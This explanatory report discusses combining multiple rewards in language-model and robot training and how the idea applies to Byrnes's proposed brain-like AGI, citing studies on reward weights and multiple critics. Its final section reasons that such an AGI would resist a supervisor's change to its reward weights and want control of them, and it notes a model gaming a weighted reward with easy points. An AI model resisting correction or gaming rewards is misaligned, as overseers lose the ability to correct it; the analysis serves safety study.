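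Other experiments support the basic idea. In *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards* (2025), using a trained scorer to choose between continuations moved the answers predictably towards the chosen objective. *Common-agency Games for Multi-Objective Test-Time Alignment* (2026) has users set the weights themselves. However, *MATO* (2026) points out that such methods need a trained scorer for every preference, and that these take substantial resources to produce as new objectives come up. Similarly, the designers of a brain-like AGI could change the weight of an existing drive at once, but they would have to train an estimate for a new one.

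The language-model systems also have the problem seen in the example of the trip to the library. Son and colleagues' value functions predict what the fixed model would write if left alone, but the system will keep choosing between the model's suggestions.

Changing a reward's weight can also have surprisingly little effect. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained language models to solve maths problems, with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying under 4,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Cutting the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how often answers went over the limit. On a hard set of competition problems, the number of long answers clearly rose only when the weight was cut to 0.25. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the length target being much easier to meet than the accuracy target.

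The choice between plans P and Q also has a threshold, switching from P to Q when the weight on curiosity falls below 0.8, so cutting the weight from 1 to 0.85 would not change the choice. Byrnes expects complicated effects in people too. He agrees with a reader that much of the variation in human personality comes from different weights on innate rewards, but he thinks two people can be equally outgoing for different reasons.

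Liu and colleagues had more success when they changed how the rewards combined. When they gave the length reward only for correct answers, one model's accuracy on the competition problems rose from 53.1 to 57.7 per cent. The share of its answers over the limit also rose, from 0.2 to 12.3 per cent.

They also found that keeping rewards separate for longer improved training. A common method compares several answers to the same question and rescales the differences in their total rewards. If one of two answers earns nothing, the other gets the same boost of about 0.71 whether it earned one reward or both. Rescaling each reward before adding them raises the boost to about 1.41 for an answer that earned both. On a test of software tool use, this change raised a small model's accuracy from 30.2 to 32.8 per cent. But the common method has no critic, and it loses the difference between one reward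 and two when it rescales the total. An ordinary critic trained on the total would still distinguish a reward of 1 from a reward of 2, so this result isn't direct evidence for giving a brain-like AGI several critics.

Another weakness of simple addition is that a high score on one measure can make up for a low score on another. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes training a language model on a weighted sum of rewards for correct answers and for good working habits, such as keeping costs down. The model could make up for wrong answers by collecting the easier points for good habits. Byrnes worries about a more dangerous version of this in an AGI. If a plan scored 30 for curiosity, 1 for the supervisor's wishes and −20 for norms, its total of 11 would easily beat both P and Q. He would prefer a formula with strongly diminishing returns, or a minimum score that a plan must reach on each safety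 measure. Separate estimates make such a minimum possible, since a single critic would output only the total.

In robotics, the main benefit of using several critics so far has been easier training. *Learning Humanoid Standing-up Control across Diverse Postures* (2025) reports that a robot struggled to learn to stand up with a single critic, so the researchers used four, each with its own group of rewards. In *Embrace Collisions* (2025), a single critic performed about as well as several, but training took much longer and the robot's joints accelerated more abruptly. *APEX* (2025) used one critic for moving like an expert and another for completing the task, which made the results depend less on the exact weights.

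Such comparisons are easy to get wrong. In *Critic Architecture Matters*, Yardımcı (2026) trained one humanoid robot with a single critic for walking and reaching, and another with two critics. In simulation, the robot with two critics reached its targets 3.5 times as fast. But the test had fixed both robots' fingers open, and the robot with one critic had learned to reach while moving its fingers. When Yardımcı let it move them again, the robot with two critics was only 1.3 times as fast. Yardımcı trained each design only once, and the two runs also differed in their learning rule, tasks and reward weights, so even the smaller difference may not be due to the critics.

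### Who controls the weights?

A robot learning to stand up can't stop engineers from changing its weights, and a fixed language model can't learn to exploit its scorers' mistakes. A brain-like AGI's Thought Generator, however, would keep learning to produce thoughts that score well, including some that the scorers rate too highly. The arithmetic of recombining estimates should still work in such a machine, but it's much less clear that the machine would let its designers control the weights.

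Before the supervisor cuts the weight on curiosity, the machine scores P at 6 and Q at 5. If it foresees that the cut will make it choose Q, then by its present standards it should be willing to sacrifice up to 1 point to prevent the cut. This is the usual motive for protecting present values.

One of Byrnes's readers wondered whether a machine might understand this without being moved by it, as Byrnes is unmoved by what he has read about cocaine. But he or she also gave a reason to doubt this: an AI playing a video game will avoid a powerful enemy it has never fought, because it already cares about winning.

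Byrnes agreed that an AGI with goals about the future would want to take control of the weights, other things being equal, and he edited his essay to say so. He also admitted that he had no good plan for using adjustable weights to make an AGI safe, and had kept the idea in the essay in case somebody else could think of one.
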